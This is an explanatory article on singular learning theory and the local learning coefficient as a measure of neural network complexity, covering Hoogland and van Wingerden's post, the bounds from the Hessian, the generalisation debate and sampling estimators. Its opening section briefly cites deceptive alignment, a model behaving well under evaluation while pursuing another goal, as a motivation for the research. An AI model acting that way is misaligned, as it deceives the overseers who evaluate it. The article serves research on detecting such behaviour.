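# Hoogland and van Wingerden's "You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong" and the local learning coefficient

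## What the post argues and how the learning coefficient is defined

The local learning coefficient is a number that measures how complex a trained neural network is at one setting of its parameters. It describes how fast the volume of nearby settings that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed gap in performance narrows. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models with redundant parameters. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, made the case for it to people who work on AI safety. They posted it on the forum LessWrong on 11 October 2023, eleven days before the announcement of Timaeus, the research organisation that Hoogland directs.

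Much of the post explains other people's work, including a paper that Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei had released that August, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. The paper has since gained two authors and a new title, and the current version is Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Hoogland and van Wingerden add a reason for anyone worried about AI to want to know a model's learning coefficient.

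Two networks can score the same on every test and still behave differently on inputs the tests left out. The worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing some other goal. Hoogland and van Wingerden ask whether a measurement could distinguish such a model from an honest one, but they report no experiment on it. As a first step, they would settle for predicting whether two models will continue to behave alike. They also want to compare a network with earlier versions of itself to detect sudden changes during training, because they think most of the risk lies in abrupt, unwanted shifts in a model's values or capabilities. When a reader asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive abruptly, the authors replied that not all of them would, but that the abrupt ones are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them.

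### Parameters, loss and redundancy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss measures how badly the function's predictions fit the data, so lower is better. The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss at every setting of the parameters. With two parameters, it is a surface over a plane, with hills and valleys, and with d parameters it sits over a d-dimensional space. Training moves the parameters downhill. The definitions below use the average loss over the distribution the data is drawn from. Researchers can't observe this average, so they substitute the loss on a finite dataset.

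Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, each parameter setting gives a different function, and the predictions change at a nonzero rate whichever direction the parameters move. The Fisher information matrix describes this rate. A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function at a = 2, b = 3 as at a = 1, b = 6, or at any other point on the curve ab = 6. This freedom to move the parameters with little or no change in loss is called degeneracy.

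Hoogland and van Wingerden reject the obvious ways of comparing two models because of degeneracy. Comparing weights fails because very different weights can implement the same function, and very similar weights can implement different functions. Comparing behaviour also fails, because an evaluator would need an astronomical number of inputs to characterize a model. Instead, they follow mathematicians in looking for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same however the object is described.

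Parameter count is the traditional candidate for measuring complexity, but it works badly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites the result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Large networks can memorise noise in this way, yet they still generalise well on real data, and bounds based on parameter count cannot explain why. An even simpler problem for the post's purposes is that the count stays the same throughout training.

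### From volume to an exponent

Hoogland and van Wingerden start from the intuition that a simple solution sits in a broad basin. Given a solution and a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the surrounding parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. Finding a region that fills an eighth of the search space takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits, and in general the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction filled. Broader basins therefore take fewer bits to specify, which is one way of making Occam's razor precise.

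Nobody can compute V(ε) for a real network, though, because the space has too many dimensions and the true loss isn't available. The usual workaround is to approximate the valley floor with a paraboloid. Its shape comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. The paraboloid's volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of those curvatures. In a singular model some curvatures are zero, often a majority of them according to the post, so the formula gives an infinite volume. People patch this by adding a small constant to each zero. The volume is then finite, but it depends on the constant, and it still shrinks as ε^(d/2), as if the loss were quadratic in every direction.

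What Hoogland and van Wingerden propose to measure is the rate at which the volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. Watanabe found the general form of that rate, and Lau and colleagues state it for the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the basin. The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ, which is the form the post uses. For the whole parameter space rather than a neighbourhood, the corresponding exponent is Watanabe's global learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold.

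In a regular model, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so a tolerance of ε allows each parameter a range proportional to √ε. With d parameters, the volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. For singular models, d/2 is only an upper bound.

The post's two main examples are the two-parameter losses w1⁴ + w2⁴ and w1²w2⁴. All their second derivatives are zero at the origin, so their Hessians there are identical, but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The table compares them with an ordinary bowl. Its last two columns give the share of the square −1 ≤ w1, w2 ≤ 1 where the loss is within the stated tolerance.

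| Loss | Hessian rank at origin | λ | Volume left after halving a small ε | Share within 0.01 | Share within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.00008% |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 0 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 9% | 0.09% |
| w1²w2⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 0.84 | 53% | 6% |

Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). This removes half of the good settings for the ordinary bowl but only about 16% for the most degenerate loss. After about thirteen halvings, which is roughly the step between the last two columns, the bowl keeps about 1 in 8,000 of its good settings and the most degenerate loss keeps about 1 in 10.

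λ can also be interpreted in bits. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. Lau and colleagues informally describe the coefficient as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error. A regular model with 100 parameters needs 50 bits per halving, or half a bit per parameter, while a singular model of the same size may need far fewer. Hoogland and van Wingerden were careful not to equate this with minimum description length, the principle of choosing the model that takes the fewest bits to specify. They noted that extending the principle to singular models was an open problem. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) has since connected λ to minimum description length, and treats λ below d/2 as a sign that a model may compress much further than its parameter count suggests.

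When the loss near a point is a product of even powers, one can find λ without measuring volumes by dividing 1 by each power and taking the smallest result. For w1²w2⁴, the results are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. The multiplicity m is the number of factors that give the smallest result. Levine works through a²b², where both factors give 1/2, so m = 2 and a logarithm appears. On the square from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is below ε is exactly 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with the natural logarithm. At ε = 10⁻⁶, halving ε leaves 0.74 of that area, while λ = 1/2 alone would predict 0.71. The interpretation of λ in bits holds in the limit, and the logarithm can slow the approach to it.

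Most losses are not products, but Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates turns them into products. For w1⁴ + w2⁴, substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv gives u⁴(1 + v⁴), where the second factor is never zero. This change of coordinates stretches areas by a factor of u. Each power of u in the stretching factor adds one to the numerator, so the coefficient is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, as in the table. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with millions of parameters, so the post uses an estimator.

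The exponent λ is also invariant under smooth, reversible changes of variables. Lau and colleagues show that such a change multiplies volumes near the solution by factors that stay between two positive constants, and factors bounded in this way cannot alter an exponent. Curvature, however, depends on the choice of variables. If a parameter w is measured in units ten times as large, so that w = 10u, the loss w² becomes 100u². The curvature is then a hundred times greater, but λ is still 1/2.

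### How much the Hessian can still tell

Hoogland and van Wingerden write that "minimum flatness is a terrible proxy for basin volume," and they make the same criticism of the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The two toy losses both have a Hessian of zeros, but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, which proves the narrower claim that the Hessian alone cannot determine the coefficient. In a footnote, they concede that the rank does give a lower bound on complexity, correcting an earlier version that called it an upper bound.

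The corrected version is right. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give a rigorous proof that at any local minimum of an analytic loss the rank is at most 2λ. Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, added a bound from the other side. Writing r for the rank and d for the number of parameters, the two together are

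r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

The first version of Bushnaq's post had a 3 in place of the 4; Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement a week later. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction. A direction with ordinary curvature contributes 1/2 to λ. In a direction with zero curvature, the lowest-order term cannot be cubic, because the loss would then fall on one side and the point would not be a minimum. A fourth power contributes 1/4, the most such a direction can contribute, and a perfectly flat direction contributes nothing. Both toy losses have r = 0 and d = 2, so the bounds allow anything from 0 to 1/2, and w1⁴ + w2⁴ reaches the upper bound.

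Bushnaq had not found the upper bound in the literature, but a very similar result was already there. Graziani's *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for networks with polynomial activations. The derivation uses a corollary that Graziani credits to Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010).

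How useful the bounds are depends on how degenerate the network is. If a network has a million parameters and a rank of 900,000, λ must lie between 450,000 and 475,000, which is narrow enough for many purposes. If the rank is 100,000, the range is 50,000 to 275,000. If most curvatures are zero, as the post says, real networks are closer to the second case.

Graziani proves that for a typical function that a polynomial network can compute, λ is exactly half the Hessian's rank. The remaining directions are perfectly flat, as along the curve ab = 6, and contribute nothing to λ. Higher-order terms matter only at exceptional functions, where some further direction loses its curvature without becoming flat. The post's objection to the Hessian is therefore mathematically correct, but its practical importance depends on whether training tends to end up at these exceptional functions. Two toy losses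 are not enough evidence to tell whether it does.

### What a difference in the coefficient means

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a small change to the parameters is more likely to change the loss substantially when λ is large than when it is small, since a small λ means that many nearby settings do about as well. The post also uses λ to compare models, and makes one firm claim and one disclaimer about such comparisons.

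The disclaimer that equal coefficients do not prove that two losses have similar shapes is easy to confirm. The losses w1⁴ + w2⁴ and a²b² and the one-parameter quadratic loss w² all have λ = 1/2, although their shapes are very different.

Two models can have different local learning coefficients and still compute the same function, so the post's firm claim that different coefficients show models to be "qualitatively different" needs more care than the post gives it. Graziani describes a tiny network with two parameters that, in the simplest case, turns an input x into b(ax)². If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to b²a⁴, which is the post's second toy loss. At the solution a = 0, b = ½, the loss grows as a⁴ and the local coefficient is 1/4. At the solution a = ½, b = 0, it grows as b² and the coefficient is 1/2. Both solutions output zero for every input,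 and their coefficients differ because the loss has a different shape around each one.

The claim holds if a "model" means a setting of the parameters together with its neighbourhood, because no smooth relabelling can match the loss in one neighbourhood to the loss in another with a different coefficient. It fails if a "model" means a function from inputs to outputs. A difference in λ alone doesn't show whether two models behave differently or only store the same behaviour in different ways, which is awkward for a tool advertised first as a way to predict how models will behave on new data.

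Hoogland and van Wingerden call λ the most principled way to compare models, apart from the loss itself, because it comes from Watanabe's theory and is not ad hoc. But for a real network, λ can only be estimated by sampling, and the estimate, λ̂, depends on settings such as the step size and the number of samples, while the true coefficient does not. Away from a local minimum, the estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. They care less about the exact value than about ranking models correctly, so that the more complex of two models gets the higher estimate, and in October 2023 they listed confirming even this as future work. They warn that the techniques are "finicky" and, as a research tool, require as much caution as any other sampling in high dimensions.

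## Theory: does a lower coefficient mean a simpler model that generalises better?

Hoogland and van Wingerden wrote that neural networks are "intrinsically biased towards simpler solutions." They support this with a theorem of Watanabe's about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings, the prior, and reweights it as data arrive to get the posterior. Applying the theorem to real networks requires two further assumptions, that a low λ means a simple function and that gradient descent, which trains networks by reducing their error in small steps, behaves like a Bayesian learner. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and so is whether the theorem applies at realistic amounts of data.

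### The free energy formula

The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalisation. A region whose free energy is lower by 5 has about 150 times the weight. For n samples, Watanabe's formula is

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the average loss per sample at the best setting in the region, and the logarithms are natural. The loss must be the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data.

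The formula follows roughly from the volume law that defines λ. n samples barely distinguish two settings whose losses differ by less than 1/n, because their total log-likelihoods differ by less than 1. The weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives the other two terms. The overall size of the basin adds only a constant, which becomes negligible relative to the other terms as n grows.

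The first term penalises inaccuracy in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity only in proportion to log n. The posterior can therefore favour simple solutions when data are scarce and more accurate ones as data accumulate. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is 10 lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the simpler solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, which holds up to about n = 9,100. The posterior then switches abruptly to the more accurate solution, and the post calls this switch a phase transition. At 8,600 samples the posterior favours the simpler solution by about 100 to 1, and at 9,600 it favours the more accurate one by about 75 to 1.

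The constant terms can change the number of samples at which the switch happens. If they favour the simpler solution by 10, it happens at about 10,200 samples instead. Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, told Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the constant term was large enough to matter in experiments on a small toy model.

Troiani and Murfet (2026) list the theorem's conditions in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The samples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, the parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the prior must be smooth and positive. The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A further condition on the variance of the log-likelihood implies that all the best settings make the same predictions. Networks built from ReLU units, which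 output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, are not analytic because the units have a kink at zero. Smooth units can approximate them, but a theorem about the limit of infinite data is sensitive to such small changes.

### Generalisation error

The same theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. "Error" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the learner's predictions, which measures how much the two differ. This fits the free energy formula, because one more sample raises λ log n by about λ/n. With 10,000 samples, a model with λ = 50 has an expected error of about 0.005. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so its expected error is about 0.05.

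The learner in this result averages the predictions of every parameter setting, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can do that for a large network, and Murfet called it "radically intractable." Engineers instead train one network and test it. Watanabe also has results for an error closer to that network's test error, but this error depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation, as well as on λ. The new data must also come from the same distribution as the training data, which is a serious limitation for Hoogland and van Wingerden, who want to predict how models behave on inputs unlike those they were tested on.

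### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In November 2023, a month after the post, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued on LessWrong that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse criticised the theory as a whole, but the argument also applies to the post's sentence about simpler solutions.

Skalse starts from the fact that networks able to memorise noise still tend to generalise, so training must favour some functions over others. Watanabe's theorem shows that a Bayesian learner eventually favours solutions with low λ, but no theorem shows that these solutions are simple functions. Without such a theorem, Skalse argues, the generalisation result is "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the learner does well by the standards of its own prior, which may not match the problems people care about.

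Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit a dataset whose only point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant is intuitively simpler, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

The example doesn't work as stated. The following calculation is not from Skalse or the people who replied. With a single data point at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum at the same rate, so at every solution the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays flat in the other fourteen. Therefore λ = 1/2 at every solution, whichever function the parameters encode.

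If the data instead cover enough inputs to fix all five coefficients, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors that share no parameters, so their values of λ add. Each error contributes 1/2, even when the coefficient's target is zero and the error has a form such as θ₂²θ₃². Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2.

Only their multiplicities differ. A squared product of k parameters has multiplicity k at the origin, and the combined multiplicity of the five errors is the sum of their multiplicities minus 4. This gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 − 4 = 11 for x⁴ and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 − 4 = 7 for the constant. x⁴ is therefore slightly easier for the model to learn, as Skalse intended, but only because of the weak log log n term. At a million samples, its free energy is about 10.5 lower than the constant's.

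Skalse is still right that λ need not reflect how simple a function is, as a smaller model shows. Let f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, again with enough data to fix both coefficients. Near x⁴, where a = 1 and b = 0, the loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant 1, where a = 0 and b = 1, the loss is quadratic in both directions, so λ = 1. By this measure, the quartic x⁴ is simpler than the constant 1. Cubing a instead of b reverses the order, even though the model can still compute the same functions.

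Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. The coefficient already depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the data distribution. The repaired example supports Forré, since moving the cube changes only the map and λ changes with it. But the example doesn't settle the dispute, because someone still has to show that the maps of neural networks give simpler functions a lower λ.

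Murfet's reply separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than classical statistics would recommend can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, since λ can be far below half the parameter count. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Murfet agreed that existing results are far from answering this. The theory turns it into the question of why networks trained on natural data have a low λ.

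Murfet also conceded that introductions to the theory had misled some researchers into believing that it answered the second question. He called the title of an earlier post by Hoogland, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, "clickbaity," but defended its contents. The research organisation FAR.AI also makes the stronger claim in its summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, crediting the theory with explaining why neural networks generalise.

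The two sides held similar views on neural networks. Skalse called the polynomial pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in networks. One commenter sketched a reason. Suppose that a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and a network with four is learning it. The spare neuron can copy another neuron's input weights and take over any share of its output weight, or it can have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights. This freedom disappears if fitting the data requires all four neurons. Data from a smaller network therefore lead to more degeneracy and a lower λ in the learner. The argument is plausible, but "simple" here means only that a small network can compute the function.

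Troiani and Murfet have since connected λ to the Solomonoff distribution, which defines simplicity independently of neural networks. It gives each string of data the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits, would produce it, so strings with short programs are likely. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that samples parameters from a model's prior on an ever finer grid and then generates data from them. The probability it gives to any dataset is within a factor of about 5 of the Bayesian value. The code length of the data, defined as minus the logarithm of their Solomonoff probability, is therefore at most nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded amount.

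This does link λ to program length, but only through an upper bound, so it doesn't answer Skalse. In a discretised version of the repaired example, a program could hard-code the constant function, and its length would then not include the λ log n term. The bound would still hold but would greatly overstate the constant function's complexity.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A reader of the original post asked whether the bias towards simplicity belonged to neural networks or to Bayesian learning. The authors replied that it belongs to singular models, including neural networks, under Bayesian learning. For gradient descent they offered no proof, only evidence that the estimated coefficient starts near zero and rises during training across many kinds of model. This reply is more careful than the post. The evidence shows that networks tend to become more complex as they learn,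 but not that training picks the simplest of several equally accurate solutions.

Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification. The best support for it came from simplified systems. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, often learn a crude approximation first and then add detail one dimension at a time, at least when their initial weights are small. Their λ rises with each step, in the order the Bayesian theory predicts. In the earlier toy model, gradient descent also seemed to make the choices the posterior favours.

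The theory is more likely to be useful for comparing two similar solutions that training might reach than two that are far apart. When they are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path that training takes, and the posterior contains no information about paths. Murfet didn't think the missing proof should stop anybody from measuring λ, because λ also describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, regardless of how the network reached them.

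Skalse was less worried about this gap than Murfet was, because he thought experiments had shown that gradient descent is quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Even if he is right about that, his objection about simplicity remains.

### Does the limit ever arrive?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had earlier tightened Bushnaq's bound, accepts the Bayesian setting and Watanabe's mathematics. But Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning...*, argues that real networks never have enough data for the formula to apply. The theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while n grows without limit. In the worst case, the formula becomes accurate only when n is exponentially large in some power of that number, which is already large for real networks. Vaintrob admits that this is weak evidence by itself, since worst cases often don't occur in practice.

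His other general argument is that singularities are fragile. The one-parameter loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 0.001w² raises the limiting λ to 1/2, because the loss is then quadratic close enough to zero. This happens however small the added term is. But the quadratic term dominates only once the loss is below about one millionth, so with far fewer than a million samples the loss still behaves roughly like w⁴, and the coefficient that matters in practice is close to 1/4. Some degeneracy survives small changes because the architecture guarantees it, but Vaintrob thinks this accounts for little of what researchers measure. Graziani's result for polynomial networks suggests the same, since in it higher-order terms matter only for exceptional functions.

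The first of Vaintrob's two examples is a two-layer network that learns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Physicists have analysed this network with mean-field theory, which, as *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains, replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer by averaging over many neurons. Each neuron then adds a fixed amount to the measured complexity. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm these predictions. The amount comes from an integral over the whole distribution of weights, not from a single singular point. The amount is also not a rational number, which a true λ would have to be.

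The second example is a linear network that learns to write a matrix M as a product of two others, a simple stand-in for a common way of fine-tuning large models. Its behaviour depends on the singular values of M, which measure how strongly M stretches inputs in different directions. The formula gives a useful prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero value. In real weight matrices, the singular values decline gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

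Treating the small values as zero doesn't make the formula apply. If α = 0.5 and we keep the first 100 values, the hundredth is 0.1, so n must be much larger than 100. The next is 0.0995, and ignoring it requires n to be much smaller than 101. No n satisfies both conditions, and moving the cutoff doesn't help. Vaintrob says the resulting prediction is wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy, though he leaves out most of the mathematics and admits that the step from fine-tuning to this linear model is sketchy.

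In a follow-up, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose a case where the limit is well understood. A network with 256 parameters and smooth tanh units learns to output zero. He expected the estimate to level off at λ = 64, but only after more data than the visible universe could hold. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the true λ is much lower, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob accepted it but kept his argument, saying that the free energy still stays below the limiting prediction until n is extremely large. The correction weakens his most striking claim, because the estimate needs less data to reach a lower ceiling.

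Gerraty also disputed how far the example generalises. In some two-layer linear and ReLU networks, λ doesn't grow with the network's width, so the amount of data needed may not either. Vaintrob agreed about the linear case. How much data is needed before the formula applies therefore depends on the architecture, and neither worked this out for a large language model.

Defenders of the theory have mostly replied that experiments must settle this. Murfet had already told Skalse that theory alone could not establish whether the formula was valid, and that it had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in the toy model. In the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one defender added that physicists routinely use such approximations away from the limit. A critic answered that heavily overparameterised networks probably start to generalise before the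 terms in λ outweigh those the formula neglects. If that guess is right, λ cannot be the main reason that they generalise. Neither side has shown which terms dominate in a large network, but the critic's position looks stronger so far because real weight matrices show no clean gap.

Vaintrob wants researchers to keep measuring λ̂, the estimated coefficient, but to read it as a thermodynamic quantity. LaMont and Wiggins (2017) had already worked out such a reading in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, where the number of samples corresponds to inverse temperature and a "learning capacity" corresponds to heat capacity. In classical physics, each direction in which energy rises quadratically adds one half to the heat capacity, in suitable units, just as each parameter of a regular model adds one half to λ. A heat capacity can be measured at any temperature, whereas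 the true λ is its limit as the temperature goes to zero.

On this reading, λ̂ can be a sound measure of how much freedom a network has at a given resolution, even if the number doesn't come from a singularity. Vaintrob would equate it with the geometry of a singularity only for very small models, with perhaps 20 parameters, and for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks. Elsewhere the value can change with n, so researchers can compare two models only if they measure both at the same scale.

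## Estimating the coefficient and testing the estimates

Lau and colleagues derive the estimator that the post uses by solving the free energy formula for λ. If the free energy F of a region is about nL + λ log n, then λ is about (F − nL)/log n. F is hard to compute because it is minus the logarithm of an integral over all the nearby parameter settings, and for a network with a million parameters that integral has a million dimensions.

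### From an integral to an average loss

In 2013, Watanabe introduced the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which avoids computing the integral. Suppose we draw random parameter settings near a solution w*, each with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), where β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the draws follow the posterior if we ignore the prior, and at smaller β they spread further into settings with higher loss.

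The average loss of these draws exceeds the loss at w* by about λ/(nβ). Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive this in a few lines. The volume law implies that the integral of e^(−nβL) is roughly e^(−nβL(w*)) (nβ)^(−λ). Differentiating the logarithm of the integral with respect to β gives −n times the average loss. Differentiating the logarithm of the approximation gives −nL(w*) − λ/β. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the estimator:

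λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

Watanabe sets β = 1/log n, which makes n times the average loss equal to nL(w*) + λ log n, the leading terms of the free energy. With n = 10,000, β is about 0.109 and nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled settings have an average loss 0.02 higher than the solution's, λ̂ is about 22.

The draws also have to stay near w*. Lau and colleagues multiply each setting's probability by e^(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), which pulls the draws toward w* with a strength set by γ. They conjecture that this leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of γ.

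To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (h/2) × [−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here h is the step size, L_B is the loss on a small random batch of data, and the noise is Gaussian with variance h in each parameter. The first term moves the parameters toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. On a small ReLU network, SGLD's estimates were similar to those from a much slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors.

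### What the estimator can confuse

Write τ for nβ and consider a single direction in which the loss is aw²/2. Its true contribution to λ is 1/2, whatever the curvature a. But the spring narrows the spread of the samples, and the direction contributes only

½ × τa/(τa + γ)

to the estimate. If τa = 900 and γ = 100, this is 0.45. If both are 100, it is 0.25. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ also contributes 0.25 when γ is negligible, and in that case 0.25 is the right answer. The estimator therefore can't distinguish a weakly curved direction from one with no curvature at all, which is the distinction behind the post's case against the Hessian.

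Stopping the sampler early has a similar effect. If γ is negligible and the sampler starts at w*, the direction contributes ½(1 − e^(−τaht)) after t steps. When τaht is small, this is approximately proportional to a, so a short run partly measures curvature.

The spring also makes the estimate depend on the units of the parameters, because it acts on ordinary distance in parameter space. Lau and colleagues tested one such change of units by multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a factor and dividing the next by the same factor, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling.

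An estimate is negative when the samples' average loss is lower than the loss at w*. This can happen if training stopped before reaching a minimum or if the samples drift into a better region. With nβ = 1,086, an average that is 0.01 lower gives λ̂ ≈ −11. Smaller steps or shorter runs can prevent this, but the samples may then explore too little. A larger γ can also prevent it, but may outweigh the loss's effect on the samples. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 in such cases and using smaller steps with longer runs.

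Hoogland and van Wingerden found that the step size matters most. Steps that are too small give low estimates because the samples haven't spread out yet, and steps that are too large give high estimates or make the sampler diverge.

### Tests with known answers

Deep linear networks offer the best check because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated about 550 of these networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the formula's values across the whole range. The estimates were also accurate at a solution found by training instead of the one that had generated the data.

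This is impressive, especially since the largest networks had about a hundred times as many parameters as data points. But Lau and colleagues had to retune the sampler for each range of sizes, and real networks have no known answer to tune against. The task was also favourable. The researchers gave many of the matrices a reduced rank, so most of the target functions had some singular values of exactly zero. Vaintrob expects the limiting theory to work in that situation, but the singular values of real weight matrices don't divide so cleanly into zero and nonzero.

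Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest local coefficient among all the best solutions, but Lau and colleagues took their estimates at randomly chosen ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland, a co-author of the post, point out in *From Global to Local* (2025) that Lau and colleagues had therefore compared their estimates with a lower bound on the right answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark in which they know the local coefficient at each solution. It includes maximally degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters. It also includes more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

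Hoogland and van Wingerden compared five samplers. All five could get the average right at some step size, but many ordinary SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ordering pairs of solutions correctly, which the two researchers had said they cared about most.

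The errors depended on the solution as well as on the sampler. Ordinary SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. If training moved a network from a typical solution to one of the most degenerate, SGLD would exaggerate the fall in λ.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried the samplers on single attention heads in a small language model. When the steps were too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly by returning no number, while ordinary SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning. This model has no exact answer to check the estimates against, so their evidence against SGLD is that its estimates were inconsistent and its loss curves had more spikes.

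They also explain why the existing convergence proofs don't cover any of this. In a linear network with two or more layers, the gradient of the loss grows faster than linearly far from the solution, and a 2011 theorem shows that the basic version of the algorithm then diverges. In practice the samples often stay close enough to the solution to be useful, though nobody has yet explained why.

### Formulas for quadratic networks

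Cullen and colleagues derived exact formulas for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of K neurons that square their inputs. The network learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, fitting the training data early and generalising only much later.

Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. For a typical solution that generalises, the formula is therefore

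λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For an early solution that memorises the training data, they put λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. The formulas give the opposite order. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, λ is 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also say that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower λ for the generalising solution, but the network would have to use only about a third of its neurons to bring λ below the memorising limit.

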